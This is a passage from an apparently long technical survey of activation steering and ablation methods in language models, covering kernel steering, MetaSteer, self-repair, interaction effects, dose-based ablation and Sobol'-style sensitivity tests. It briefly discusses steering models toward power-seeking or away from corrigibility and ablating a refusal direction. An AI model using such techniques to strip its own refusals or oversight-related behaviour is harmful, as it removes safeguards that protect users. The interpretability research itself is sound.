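Some disagreement between directions may also come from poor training prompts rather than different kinds of input. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) describes computing a single vector, used for every input, from only the contrasting prompt pairs whose directions agree. At the same layer and strength, this vector beat the one computed from all the pairs in 67% of comparisons, though the benefit depended strongly on the model.

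#### The kernel method and its results

Curveball steering uses a polynomial kernel to map each activation into a space whose coordinates include products of the original ones, such as squares. Kernel principal component analysis then keeps the few directions in that space along which the training data vary most. In this reduced space, the method computes a difference in means and moves the input's activation along it. It then maps the result approximately back to the original space and restores the part of the activation that the reduced space could not represent.

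A constant step in the new space corresponds to a step in the original space whose length varies between inputs. If one coordinate of the new space is a², adding 1 to it moves a from 1 to 1.41, but from 3 to only 3.16. With many coordinates, the direction of the step varies too.

The table compares the method with a fixed difference-in-means vector. The first four rows give the largest rise in the probability of the matching answer, in percentage points, and the other rows give the rise in a language model's 0–100 rating of the trait.

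| Behaviour | Phi, fixed | Phi, Curveball | Llama, fixed | Llama, Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Corrigibility | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

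Curveball steering did better than the fixed vector in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons. On free text, it did better in only three of eight, and the fixed vector did better in four. In Phi, the fixed vector failed on multiple choice but raised every free-text rating by at least 61 points, so it may have needed a different strength or layer on the multiple-choice questions.

### MetaSteer

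*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) makes the steering effect depend on the prompt in another way. It adds small trained adjustments to the four matrices that each attention layer uses to compare tokens and move information between them, instead of adding a vector. The adjustments are fixed after training, but attention multiplies activations from different tokens together, so the resulting shift in the residual stream varies with the prompt.

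The adjustments are trained once per model, on pairs of better and worse responses for many concepts. The model receives the concept along with the instruction, and training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. The same adjustments are then used for new concepts.

Jafari and colleagues compared MetaSteer with a strong reference method for each benchmark. On AxBench, which tests whether a model expresses a concept while following an instruction, MetaSteer had a higher combined score than the reference, a prompt, in all six models. The score rose from 0.97 to 1.62 in Llama 3.2 3B but only from 1.53 to 1.59 in Qwen3 4B. On CLaS-Bench, which tests steering towards a chosen language, MetaSteer beat the reference by 0.7 to 9.9 points out of 100. On a personality test, both methods scored close to 5, within 0.05 points of each other.

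The AxBench gains are relative to prompting, so they don't measure the advantage over a fixed vector. Even a direct comparison would combine the effects of several differences, because MetaSteer has many more trained parameters and the model also takes the concept's name as input.

For 150 concepts, Jafari and colleagues averaged MetaSteer's shift over prompts and compared it with the vector from contrastive activation addition. The two were more similar for broad changes, such as the language or format of a reply, than for changes that depend on content, such as how to frame an argument. But comparing averages doesn't show how much the shift varies between prompts, since a shift that varies greatly could still match the fixed vector on average, and a constant shift could point in a different direction. The share ρ derived by Cai and colleagues would be a better measure, because it is the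 fraction of the individual shifts that one constant vector can reproduce.

### Better direction, better strength or more parameters?

A fixed vector can fail on an input for different reasons. If the vector's slope on that input is positive but small, the vector needs a higher strength. If the slope is negative, the same vector can still be used with a negative strength. The input needs a different direction only if the slope is close to zero. In the earlier example with slopes of 2.5 and −0.5, applying the same vector at strengths of 1 and −1 would give effects of 2.5 and 0.5, both in the intended direction.

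Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, come closest to separating strength from direction. They kept the direction at each layer fixed and computed the strength from the current activation, as

α = c·h + b,

where the vector c and the number b are learned separately for each layer from ten examples of the desired output. The table gives average accuracy over 11 tasks, in per cent. The "gated" strength comes from an earlier method that estimates when steering is needed and scales a single tuned strength accordingly.

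| Direction | Strength | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Same for all inputs | 69.0 | 74.6 | 75.9 | 46.8 |
| Difference in means | Gated | 67.7 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 48.1 |
| Difference in means | Learned | 82.2 | 87.2 | 77.5 | 58.6 |
| Random | Same for all inputs | 32.0 | 35.6 | 24.7 | 22.9 |
| Random | Learned | 72.4 | 65.6 | 63.1 | 46.5 |

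With the direction unchanged, the learned strength added about 12 to 13 points in three models and 1.6 in the fourth. A gain over a fixed vector therefore doesn't show that the vector's direction was wrong. The benefit also depended on the task. With directions from another extraction method, a fixed strength did about as well as a learned one for positive sentiment (86% against 87.5%) but much worse for step-by-step mathematics (42% against 76%).

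Learning the strength more than doubled the accuracy of random directions in most of the models, and in Qwen a random direction with a learned strength beat the difference-in-means direction with a fixed one. In Llama 3.1 8B, c and b together contain 131,104 learned numbers, compared with one tuned strength in the baseline, so they can encode much of the task even if the direction is uninformative. The gated method also varies the strength with the input, yet it did no better than a fixed strength overall, so dependence on the input is not enough. Setting c to zero and training only b would give each layer its own constant strength. Comparing that version with the full method, trained on the same examples, would measure what dependence on the input adds, though the full method would still have more parameters.

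A similar control would work for Curveball steering. The experimenter records the shift δ(x) that the method applies to each new input and replaces it with a shift of the same length along the fixed direction u:

h + ‖δ(x)‖u.

A method that computes a separate direction for each input can be compared with a version that uses one fixed direction and varies only the strength. If the fixed-direction version does as well, the original method's advantage came from choosing a better strength for each input. If the original does better, its directions matter, but they could simply be better on average. To test whether they suit particular inputs, the experimenter can give each input the direction computed for an input from another group, keeping the vector's length the same. A loss of accuracy after this swap would be evidence that a fixed direction fails locally. The swap doesn't change the number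 of trained parameters or the amount of tuning, so neither can explain the loss.

The same swap works for vectors fitted to clusters. *IDEEA* (2026) describes choosing a direction based on the nearest cluster of training activations. Using another cluster's direction at the same strength would test whether the choice matters. The layer should also stay fixed, because some methods, such as the one in *Where to Steer* (2026), choose it separately for each input. MetaSteer is harder to test because it acts at every layer. An experimenter could record its shift at one layer and add only that shift to the unmodified model, but this would leave out the effect of its shifts at the other layers.

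Researchers must choose the strength and the cluster by a rule that comes from other inputs, not by looking at the result on the test input. If the sign is free, any direction with a nonzero slope, even a random one, can raise the logit difference at a small enough strength. A rule that comes from other inputs may still not extend to new kinds of prompt, as happened when Azizian and colleagues trained gated probes on six tasks and tested them on a seventh. A nearest-cluster rule assigns a direction to every prompt, even one far from all the clusters.

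## Experiments that ablate several components together

The effect of an edit can also depend on which other components are intact, as in the earlier example of backup heads. Researchers have studied these interactions by ablating components in groups and by tracking what later layers do after an ablation.

### How later layers offset an ablation

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared two measures of a layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the most likely next token. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the experimenter replaces the layer's output with its output on another prompt. On 1,209 factual prompts, the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation also disturbs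 any later layer that relies on the missing output.

Later layers partly compensated for the ablation, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 add more to the logit. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top token, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model's developers had not used dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and that earlier researchers had suspected as the cause.

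Two mechanisms could make a logit fall by less than a head's direct effect when the head is ablated. In the first, the head adds x to the logit and a later neuron always responds by adding −0.7x, so the net contribution is 0.3x. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, even though no other component has become active. In the second, a later component adds to the logit only when the head's output is missing. Ablating the head alone cannot distinguish the two mechanisms, because the logit falls by less than x in both cases.

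*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) moved from whole layers to single attention heads and from factual prompts to ordinary training text. It defines self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect that the model recovers after the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, removing a helpful head even raised the logit of the correct token.

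One of the two contributors they identified is the final normalisation. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. This alone offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. The figure is rough because they clipped each token's share to between 0 and 100%.

The other contributor to self-repair was a small number of neurons of the −0.7x kind. In a Llama model with 11,008 neurons per layer, on more than 40% of the tokens tested, the strongest single neuron offset 10% of one head's direct effect. But the neurons differed between prompts. In a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism. They also warned that ablation can put a model in a state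 that no prompt produces, so some apparent repair may be a side effect of the ablation.

### Four runs of the model

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure how much a component's effect depends on the rest of the model. They take a clean prompt a, an altered prompt a′ and a component M, and run the model four times:

- Y(a) is the logit difference on the clean prompt.
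- Y(a, M(a′)) is the logit difference on the clean prompt when M's output comes from the altered prompt.
- Y(a′, M(a)) is the logit difference on the altered prompt when M's output comes from the clean prompt.
- Y(a′) is the logit difference on the altered prompt.

Researchers use two measures of M's importance. The removal effect, Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)), is the loss from taking M's clean output out of the clean run. The restoration effect, Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′), is the gain from putting that output into the altered run. Subtracting the second from the first gives the interaction between M and everything else:

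INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′).

Suppose M sends a signal m and the rest of the model sends a signal b, and both are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the altered one. If Y = m × b, the removal effect is 1, the restoration effect is 0 and INT is 1, because m changes Y only when b is 1. If Y is the larger of m and b, the removal effect is 0, the restoration effect is 1 and INT is −1, because either signal alone is enough to make Y equal 1.

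The size of INT depends on distance and curvature. Just after M, the residual stream is the sum of M's output and everything that bypasses M. Let δ_M and δ_B be the differences in these two parts between the clean and altered prompts. The four runs put the residual stream at the corners of a parallelogram, and

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where H̄ is the Hessian of the logit difference averaged over the parallelogram. It follows that

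|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · K,

where K is the largest curvature in any direction inside the parallelogram. The interaction is therefore small if the two prompts produce similar activations or if the later layers are almost linear between them. In the example with Y = m × b, both distances and K equal 1, so INT reaches the limit exactly.

Researchers often test ablation methods on transformers compiled from explicit instructions, because the correct answer is then known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found almost no interactions between components in 129 such models, and none at all in 99 of them. A method's success on these models is therefore weak evidence that it works on trained ones.

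### The second prompt changes the ranking

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in GPT-2 Small by removal effect and by restoration effect, then calculated the rank correlation between the two lists.

| Task | Change in the altered prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of subject and verb | One word switches between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Completing a name | The two names trade places | 0.919 |
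| Completing a year | The last two digits of the first year become 01 | 0.513 |
| Completing a name | All the names are new | 0.509 |

The correlation was even lower in larger models. It was 0.15 for names in GPT-2 Medium, where all the names were new, and 0.10 for years in GPT-2 XL.

The two results for names come from the same model and task, so the altered prompt accounts for the difference between 0.919 and 0.509. A ranking of heads by importance therefore depends on the original and altered prompts as well as the model. The number of changed words does not reliably predict how much the rankings will differ, since the altered year prompts differ from the originals by only two digits.

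A low correlation over all heads doesn't by itself show that the ranking of the important heads changes. Most heads have small effects, and changes in their order can also lower the correlation.

### Ablating the name-completion circuit

The name task uses prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the correct answer is "Mary". The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues had earlier identified a circuit for this task, made up of 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and others, called name movers, copy the remaining name to the output.

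Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated groups of heads by replacing the heads' outputs with those from an altered prompt that had new names and no repetition. The table gives averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts.

| Ablated heads | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

If the two groups acted independently, ablating all the heads would lower the logit difference by 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19. The actual drop was 2.52 smaller (calculated before rounding), giving an interaction of −2.52. On 860 of the 1,000 pairs, ablating every head lowered the logit difference less than ablating the circuit alone.

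This interaction is not a sign of backup. If the other 118 heads took over the circuit's work, ablating them after the circuit would do extra damage. It raised the logit difference by 1.08 instead. The same heads help when the circuit is intact and push towards the wrong name when it is not. (Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculate interactions from the fall in the logit difference, so backup gives a positive number. The earlier formula for φ_AB uses the logit difference itself, which reverses the sign.)

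The figure of 4.75 also overstates what the circuit contributes. Only attention heads move information between token positions, so ablating all 144 stops the original names from reaching the last position. The logit difference should then be about zero on average, which means it was about 3.7 in the intact model. Ablating the circuit alone lowers it to about −1.1, so the model favours "John" and the drop is larger than its entire original preference for "Mary".

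Researchers often test whether a circuit is complete by ablating everything outside it, which here produces the fall of 1.44. That test keeps the circuit intact, so it cannot show that the other heads do harm when the circuit is ablated.

### Backup heads and heads that depend on context

The results for single heads show why neither ranking is enough. In the table, L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

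| Head | Role | Removal effect | Restoration effect | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 0.29 | 2.58 | −2.28 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | −0.47 | 1.09 | −1.56 |
| L5H5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 1.08 | 0.02 | 1.06 |
| L4H11 | Passes on information about the previous token | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| L10H7 | Suppresses the correct name | −1.25 | −1.61 | 0.37 |

L9H9 ranks first among all heads by restoration effect but 12th by removal, and removing L9H6 improves the model's score. Four of the backup heads, which behave much like name movers, rank between 4th and 12th by restoration and between 15th and 128th by removal. Ranking heads by ablating them one at a time would miss most of their importance.

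Ranking by restoration removes INT from the measure but causes a different error. Nine circuit heads detect the repeated name or pass on information about token positions. All nine rank in the top 26 by removal, but only L5H5 ranks there by restoration. The altered prompt contains no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads supplies only part of the signal that the name movers use, and its effect depends on other heads supplying the rest.

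Both measures are averages, and the effects varied widely between prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the restoration effect was larger than its mean. If the effects were normally distributed, each of those heads would have an effect opposite in sign to its mean on at least 16% of prompts.

A head can have a negative INT without being a backup. To find which heads compensate, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated all three name movers together and measured the removal effects of the backup heads again. The effect of L10H2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31 and that of L11H2 from −0.36 to 0.24, so both became more helpful. But the effects of three of the four heads that resemble name movers changed by 0.02 or less, despite their negative INT.

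MLP layers can overlap in the same way. In the year task, ablating one early MLP lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating the next lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum of the two separate drops.

#### Searching for backups

Testing every combination of heads is impossible, so Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, propose choosing a group of heads to remove and scoring each remaining head by how much its ablation effect grows once that group is gone. The change in a head's effect on the logits equals the sum of its interactions with every non-empty subset of the removed group. Three removed heads have seven such subsets, but the experimenter needs to measure only the total.

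In tests on GPT-2 Small, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all 11 heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate ablations. The growth score separated the known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.94, against 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. When other sets of three heads that did similar damage were removed, the AUROC was 0.40, so the growth depends on which heads are removed and not just on how badly the ablation disrupts the model.

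Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while holding the backups' outputs at their original values. Performance fell by a further 0.57, which is direct evidence that the change in the backups preserves the behaviour. The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. The growth score agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### Ablation as a dose

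In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair is mostly of the −0.7x kind, in which later components oppose a signal whenever it is present and stop when it is removed. Deletion tests only one altered value of the signal, so they varied it gradually.

They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed in a single fact. In each model, they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. For a core neuron with activation a(x) on a statement and a(x′) on its partner, let m be the midpoint of the two values and Δ = a(x′) − a(x). They set the neuron to

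a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ.

The dose λ is 1 at the neuron's normal value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at its value on the partner statement. Rearranging the formula gives the dose for any replacement value v:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

Zero and mean ablation therefore also apply a dose, but the experimenter doesn't choose its size. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting the neuron to zero gives the true statement a dose of −2, well past a full swap. On another pair, with activations of 3 and 2, setting it to zero gives the true statement a dose of −5.

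Mean ablation is also not neutral for every pair. With a dataset mean of 2, the true statement in the first pair gets a dose of 0, which removes the signal. In the second pair, the true statement gets a dose of −1, which is a full swap, and the false statement gets a dose of 1, which leaves it unchanged. In the models Ahmad and colleagues tested, mean ablation produced doses as large as 5.1 in either direction.

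#### A nearly straight response

At each dose, they measured how much later neurons and other directions in the weights contributed to the correct verdict. To do so, they replaced the direction's activation with its value on the partner statement, with the core dosed in both runs, and recorded the loss in the verdict's logit difference. A negative contribution means that the direction opposes the correct verdict. They fitted the line

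E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ,

where own_r is the contribution of direction r at the midpoint and γ_r is its response to the core. If γ_r is negative, r is a counterweight, which opposes the verdict less as the core's signal weakens. If γ_r is positive, r is a relay, which passes the core's signal on.

The table compares the line with the measurements for one counterweight in Gemma 2 9B, on true statements.

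| Dose λ | Contribution predicted by the line | Measured contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.06 | −1.42 |
| −1 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| −3 | 1.85 | 1.06 |
| −5 | 3.30 | 1.18 |
| −7 | 4.76 | 1.22 |

The intermediate doses suggest that this neuron responds gradually. Someone who compared only the normal model with a strongly ablated one would see the neuron start to support the correct verdict and might call it a backup. Past a full swap, the response levels off and no longer fits the line, so Ahmad and colleagues limit their claim to the natural range, from −1 to 1.

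They report that 68 of 81 later directions follow the line in this range, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. That count is based only on whether the slope differs from zero, which doesn't show that the relationship is straight. The doses of ½ and −½, which they left out of the fit, provide better evidence. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at those doses, depending on the model.

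Still, these doses lie between the fitted ones, so any smooth curve would fit them fairly well. A quadratic curve had about a sixth of the line's squared error, after scaling for measurement noise. The response is therefore smooth and roughly straight within the natural range, with some real curvature.

Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict the size of γ_r without running the model, from how closely the direction that a core neuron writes to the residual stream aligns with the directions that later components read from it. The rank correlation between this alignment and the size of γ_r ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across models, but the alignment did not predict whether a direction was a counterweight or a relay.

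#### The same test in GPT-2

They repeated the experiment on the name task in GPT-2 Small, with L9H6 and L9H9 as the core. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. The slope for L10H7, which suppresses the correct name, was about seven times as steep as the next steepest. This fits the joint ablation by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, in which removing the name movers changed the effect of removing L10H7 from −1.25 to 0.27.

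Two of the other three heads did not respond measurably. The third, L11H10, had a curved response, and a straight line explained 41% of its variance. When Ahmad and colleagues added L10H7 to the core and dosed all three heads together, a line explained 97% of the variance in L11H10's response and was almost four times as steep. L10H7 had been absorbing most of the response. A head's measured slope therefore depends on which other heads can still respond, so γ_r is not a fixed property of the head alone.

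### One mechanism or several?

Ahmad and colleagues present the standing response as the explanation of self-repair, while Rushing and Nanda expected several mechanisms. The two accounts partly agree, since the erasing neurons that Rushing and Nanda found are counterweights. A standing response could also explain some of the noise in Rushing and Nanda's results. They replaced each head's output with its output on random text, which would give every token a different, uncontrolled dose. This is hard to check on ordinary text, because the dose formula requires a matched partner with the opposite answer, and most sentences have none.

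Normalisation remains a separate mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the change in the neurons they checked, far below the 30% reported in 2024. But they swapped the core's value instead of deleting it, and a swap does not necessarily shorten the residual stream as deletion does. They accept that their check does not apply to deletion. Gong and colleagues deleted heads and found that the backups kept about 80% of their growth when normalisation was held fixed, so normalisation contributes in that circuit but is not the main cause.

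A straight-line average also doesn't rule out components that switch on. Ahmad and colleagues tested their lines against averages over hundreds of statements. If the response to each statement jumped suddenly at a different point, the average could still be a straight line, as in the earlier example of inputs with different thresholds. Plotting the response for individual statements would help distinguish sudden jumps from gradual changes. Ahmad and colleagues say that nothing in their results excludes a component that is inactive until an ablation.

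The backups were already contributing 0.57 before the ablation, and their contribution grew as more name movers were removed. Both facts fit a standing response better than a switch, although Gong and colleagues call the backups dormant. Standing responses probably explain much of the compensation in these two tasks, but the evidence does not overturn the 2024 conclusion that self-repair has several causes.

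The experiments also cover a narrow range of tasks and models. The most detailed results come from prompts that call for a single name, year or verdict, and from models with at most 9 billion parameters. Most of the joint ablations used GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. None of these experiments measured compensation over a long reply.

### From components to directions

The interaction formula applies to steering as well, because its derivation requires only that the residual stream be a sum of two parts. Let h and h′ be the activations of two prompts of equal length, taken over all token positions, and let the later layers produce the same logit difference from either. The effects of steering on the two prompts then differ by

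E(x, α) − E(x′, α) = α vᵀ H̄ (h − h′),

where H̄ is the Hessian averaged over the parallelogram between the original and steered activations. In the earlier example of a gate with a = 2, steering changed the product by 3α + α² when b = 1 and by −α + α² when b = −3. The difference is 4α, which is what the formula gives.

This puts a limit on how far a test result extends. If steering has a positive effect E on a tested prompt at a positive strength α, it also has a positive effect on every prompt whose activation is closer than

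E / (α‖v‖K),

where K is again the largest curvature in the region. A larger measured effect or smaller curvature widens this neighbourhood. The formula is hard to use in practice because K is difficult to estimate for a real model, and a prompt outside the neighbourhood may still respond in the same way.

The dose formula also applies to directional ablation. In the two-dimensional illustration from the start, the two examples that show the behaviour have components of 7.8 and 5 along the unit vector u, and their counterparts have 0.6 and 2.2. Setting the component to zero gives the first example a dose of about −1.2 and the second about −2.6. Both end up beyond their counterparts, so the ablation removes more than the difference within each pair. If later components respond as they did in the experiments by Ahmad and colleagues, the second dose would be well outside the range where the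 response is nearly linear.

Compensation may work differently for directions than for heads. After a head is ablated, later components can write the same information back. Removing a direction at every layer prevents them from restoring the activation along that direction, but they could still produce the behaviour through other directions. The experiments on heads and neurons don't show how often this happens.

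Ahmad and colleagues suggest that ablating a refusal direction releases counterweights, which might explain why some refusals return, but they did not test this. A direct test would use matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, gradually move the activation's component along the refusal direction from its value on one request to its value on the other, and measure how later heads and neurons respond on each request. Repeating the test with the strongest counterweights held at their original values would show how much of the remaining refusal depends on them.

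## How to sample inputs and settings for a global test

Because no one can test a steering vector under every combination of prompts and settings, experimenters can test a random sample of combinations and use variance-based sensitivity analysis to estimate each factor's influence. Researchers have used this analysis inside neural networks since at least 2022.

### Early uses inside neural networks

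In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) used total Sobol' indices to find which concepts an image classifier relies on. They took crops of images from one class, such as chain saws, and broke their activations down into weighted sums of a few concept directions. These directions seemed to stand for things like the engine, the blade and the user's jeans. They then multiplied each concept's weight by an independent random number between 0 and 1, ran the rest of the network, and calculated how much of the output's variance involved each concept.

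An earlier method ranked concepts by the slope of the output along each direction, which is a local measure. The class's logit fell faster when Fel and colleagues removed the top concepts in the Sobol' ranking than when they removed the top concepts in the slope ranking. *COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) extended Fel and colleagues' method to text classifiers, including one for film reviews.

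The random multipliers are drawn independently, so the variance decomposition holds exactly for them even if the concepts usually occur together. But they can produce activations that no real image or text would.

### Swapping and zeroing the same component

In June 2026, Guo, Du and Chen applied Sobol'-style indices to transformer components in *Beyond Importance*. Their method, Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition, treats the attention heads of each layer as one group and the MLP as another. It changes a group's output at the last token in two ways. One replaces the output with the same group's output on another prompt, the donor, and the other sets it to zero. With Y for the original logit difference, the two indices are

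ST_swap = E[(Y − Y_swap)²] / (2 Var(Y)),

ST_zero = E[(Y − Y_zero)²] / (2 Var(Y)).

The contrast δ is ST_swap − ST_zero. Guo and colleagues interpret a positive δ as a sign that the group carries prompt-specific content, because the wrong content does more damage than none. They interpret a negative δ as a sign that the later layers depend on some output from the group, whatever the prompt.

The experiments used GPT-2 Small, which has 24 groups, and Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has 56. The three tasks were recalling facts, completing a name and continuing a repeated sequence, each with 500 matched pairs of prompts. Each donor was one of the ten prompts most similar to the original in logit difference and in each layer's direct contribution to the logits.

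In GPT-2 Small, the first layer's MLP had the highest swap index for factual recall, at 0.181. Three standard importance scores ranked it ninth, eleventh and thirteenth. In one example, the model correctly completed "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". When the experimenters replaced this MLP's output with its output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in", the correct answer fell from first place to 95th. In Qwen, the first layer's attention group had the highest swap index instead.

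#### How much of the new ranking comes from swapping?

The standard ablation score, which ranked the MLP ninth, is the average fall in the logit difference. If an ablation raises the logit difference by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half, the average change is 0 but the average squared change is 4. When Guo and colleagues replaced each group's output with its mean and scored the squared change, the first MLP again ranked first, at 0.103, and the next group scored 0.027. So squaring the changes probably accounts for much of the difference in rank. It is less likely to explain the MLP's thirteenth place on a gradient-based score, because that score still ranked the MLP between ninth and fourteenth when they averaged absolute values.

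The sign of δ also has a simpler possible explanation. Swapping in the wrong content may do more damage than zeroing largely because a swap moves the activation further. Suppose a group contributes an amount c to the logit difference, with mean m and variance s², and the later layers respond linearly. Swapping in an independent donor changes the output by the difference between two draws of c, which has a mean square of 2s². Zeroing changes the output by c, which has a mean square of s² + m². Then δ is positive whenever s² is larger than m², and the swap index can be up to twice the zeroing index. For the first MLP in GPT-2 Small, the swap index was 2.31 times the zeroing index, not far above that limit.

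Guo and colleagues checked the sign of δ by using mean ablation instead of zeroing, and it stayed positive. In the linear case it has to stay positive, because mean ablation has a mean square of only s². A ratio above 2, such as the 5.37 for the first MLP in Qwen, is better evidence that more than distance is involved.

They also tested the ranking by keeping only the top groups and zeroing the rest. The intact GPT-2 Small answered 91.2% of the factual prompts correctly. With two groups left, it answered 70.0% correctly under the swap ranking and 57.4% under the ablation ranking. With eight groups left, the two rankings gave almost the same accuracy (81.6% and 81.4%), although the swap ranking preserved more of the logit difference.

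#### An index for which prompts?

The overall index of 0.181 is an average over very different kinds of fact. The index was 0.93 for one relation in the dataset, 0.57 for another, and 0.10 or less for half of the 22 relations. A dataset with a different mix of relations would have given a different overall index, and perhaps a different ranking.

A smaller experiment used donor prompts that shared either the subject or the relation with the original prompt. The first MLP's index was 0.214 when both differed, 0.172 when the subject was the same and 0.081 when the relation was the same. The MLP therefore seems to carry mainly information about the relation. This form of conditional resampling could also show whether a steering vector's failures depend on the topic or the template.

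### Why these are not true Sobol' indices

A true total index cannot exceed 1, because a factor cannot account for more than all of the variance. An estimate above 1 means the intervention did something other than redraw a factor, or the sample is too small. Suppose the logit difference has a mean of 3 and a variance of 1, and swapping one component breaks the computation, so the mean falls to 0. The average squared change is then at least 9, and the index is at least 9/(2 × 1) = 4.5.

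In GPT-2 Small, the index exceeded 1 for 3 of the 72 combinations of group and task, all in the first layer. Guo and colleagues excluded these from their interpretation. But an unrealistic intervention can also have an index below 1. Replacing the first MLP's output with random noise gave an index of 0.101 on factual recall, more than half the value for matched donors, and didn't trigger the warning.

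The paper limits the distance between the swap index and an ideal Sobol' index for independent components:

|ST_swap − ST*| ≤ (16Bε_int + 3ε_dep) / v₀.

Here B is the largest possible size of the output, and v₀ is a lower bound on its variance in the ideal case. ε_int measures how far a swap is from a clean redraw of one component, and ε_dep measures how much the dependence between components changes the result. Choosing similar donors can reduce ε_int but not ε_dep. Nobody can calculate the limit for a real model, because neither error is directly observable.

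Matching made little difference. The first MLP's index ranged from 0.124 to 0.189 as the number of candidate donors varied, and it was 0.167 with random donors. Dependence between the factors is a larger problem, because a total index requires the other factors to stay fixed, but changing the first MLP alters every later layer. When Guo and colleagues held the outputs of the late layers at their original values, 82% of the swap's squared effect disappeared, so an index that kept those layers fixed would be less than a fifth as large.

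A test of a steering vector can avoid this difficulty by treating the prompt and the experimental settings as the factors. The experimenter chooses these directly, and the model's internal components can change in response.

### A global test of one steering vector

The design below follows from the mathematics of sensitivity analysis, but it is a proposal, not an established standard. None of the steering experiments described earlier used it in full.

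The experimenter first writes down the claim and its target distribution. Suppose a company wants a vector that reduces needless refusals in its chat assistant. The target distribution could be the requests users sent last month, along with the system prompts used at the time. The outcome is the steering effect E(x, α).

The next step is to list everything that the claim allows to vary.

| Factor | Possible values | How to draw them |
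|---|---|---|
| Question, including its topic | Real requests | At random from the target distribution |
| Template | Ten formats | Each equally likely |
| System prompt | Those that deployers use | In proportion to use |
| Strength | 0.5 to 1.5 times the intended strength | Uniformly |
| Layer | The intended layer and two on either side | Each equally likely |

Strength and layer are chosen in deployment, but *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) notes that analysts can treat chosen settings as random variables, usually with a uniform distribution. If the company will use only one strength and one layer, it should fix them in the test, because varying them has no bearing on its claim. If it claims that the exact settings hardly matter, it must vary both together. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* found that the best strength depends on the layer, and that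 for some concepts a small change in either one sharply reduces the effect.

A vector computed at one layer may not suit another, so the experimenter normally computes one for each layer. The result then applies to the set of vectors as a whole. The experimenter also needs to rescale the steering strengths by the typical norm of the residual stream at each layer.

#### Two samples

The experiment needs two samples of prompts. The first is a simple random sample from the target distribution that keeps each request's original template and system prompt. It is used to estimate the mean effect, the lower tail (for example, the effect that 95% of inputs exceed) and the share of anti-steerable inputs.

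The second sample draws each factor independently of the others and provides the total indices. It can't replace the first sample, because drawing the factors independently changes how often each combination of values occurs, so its average will not be the average that users experience.

The total indices show which factors the effect depends on, but they are shares of the variance, so they don't show how large the variance is. If every effect is between 1.4 and 1.6, the question could have a total index of 1 and the vector would still satisfy the size claim. The experimenter should therefore report the variance along with the indices.

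#### Control vectors

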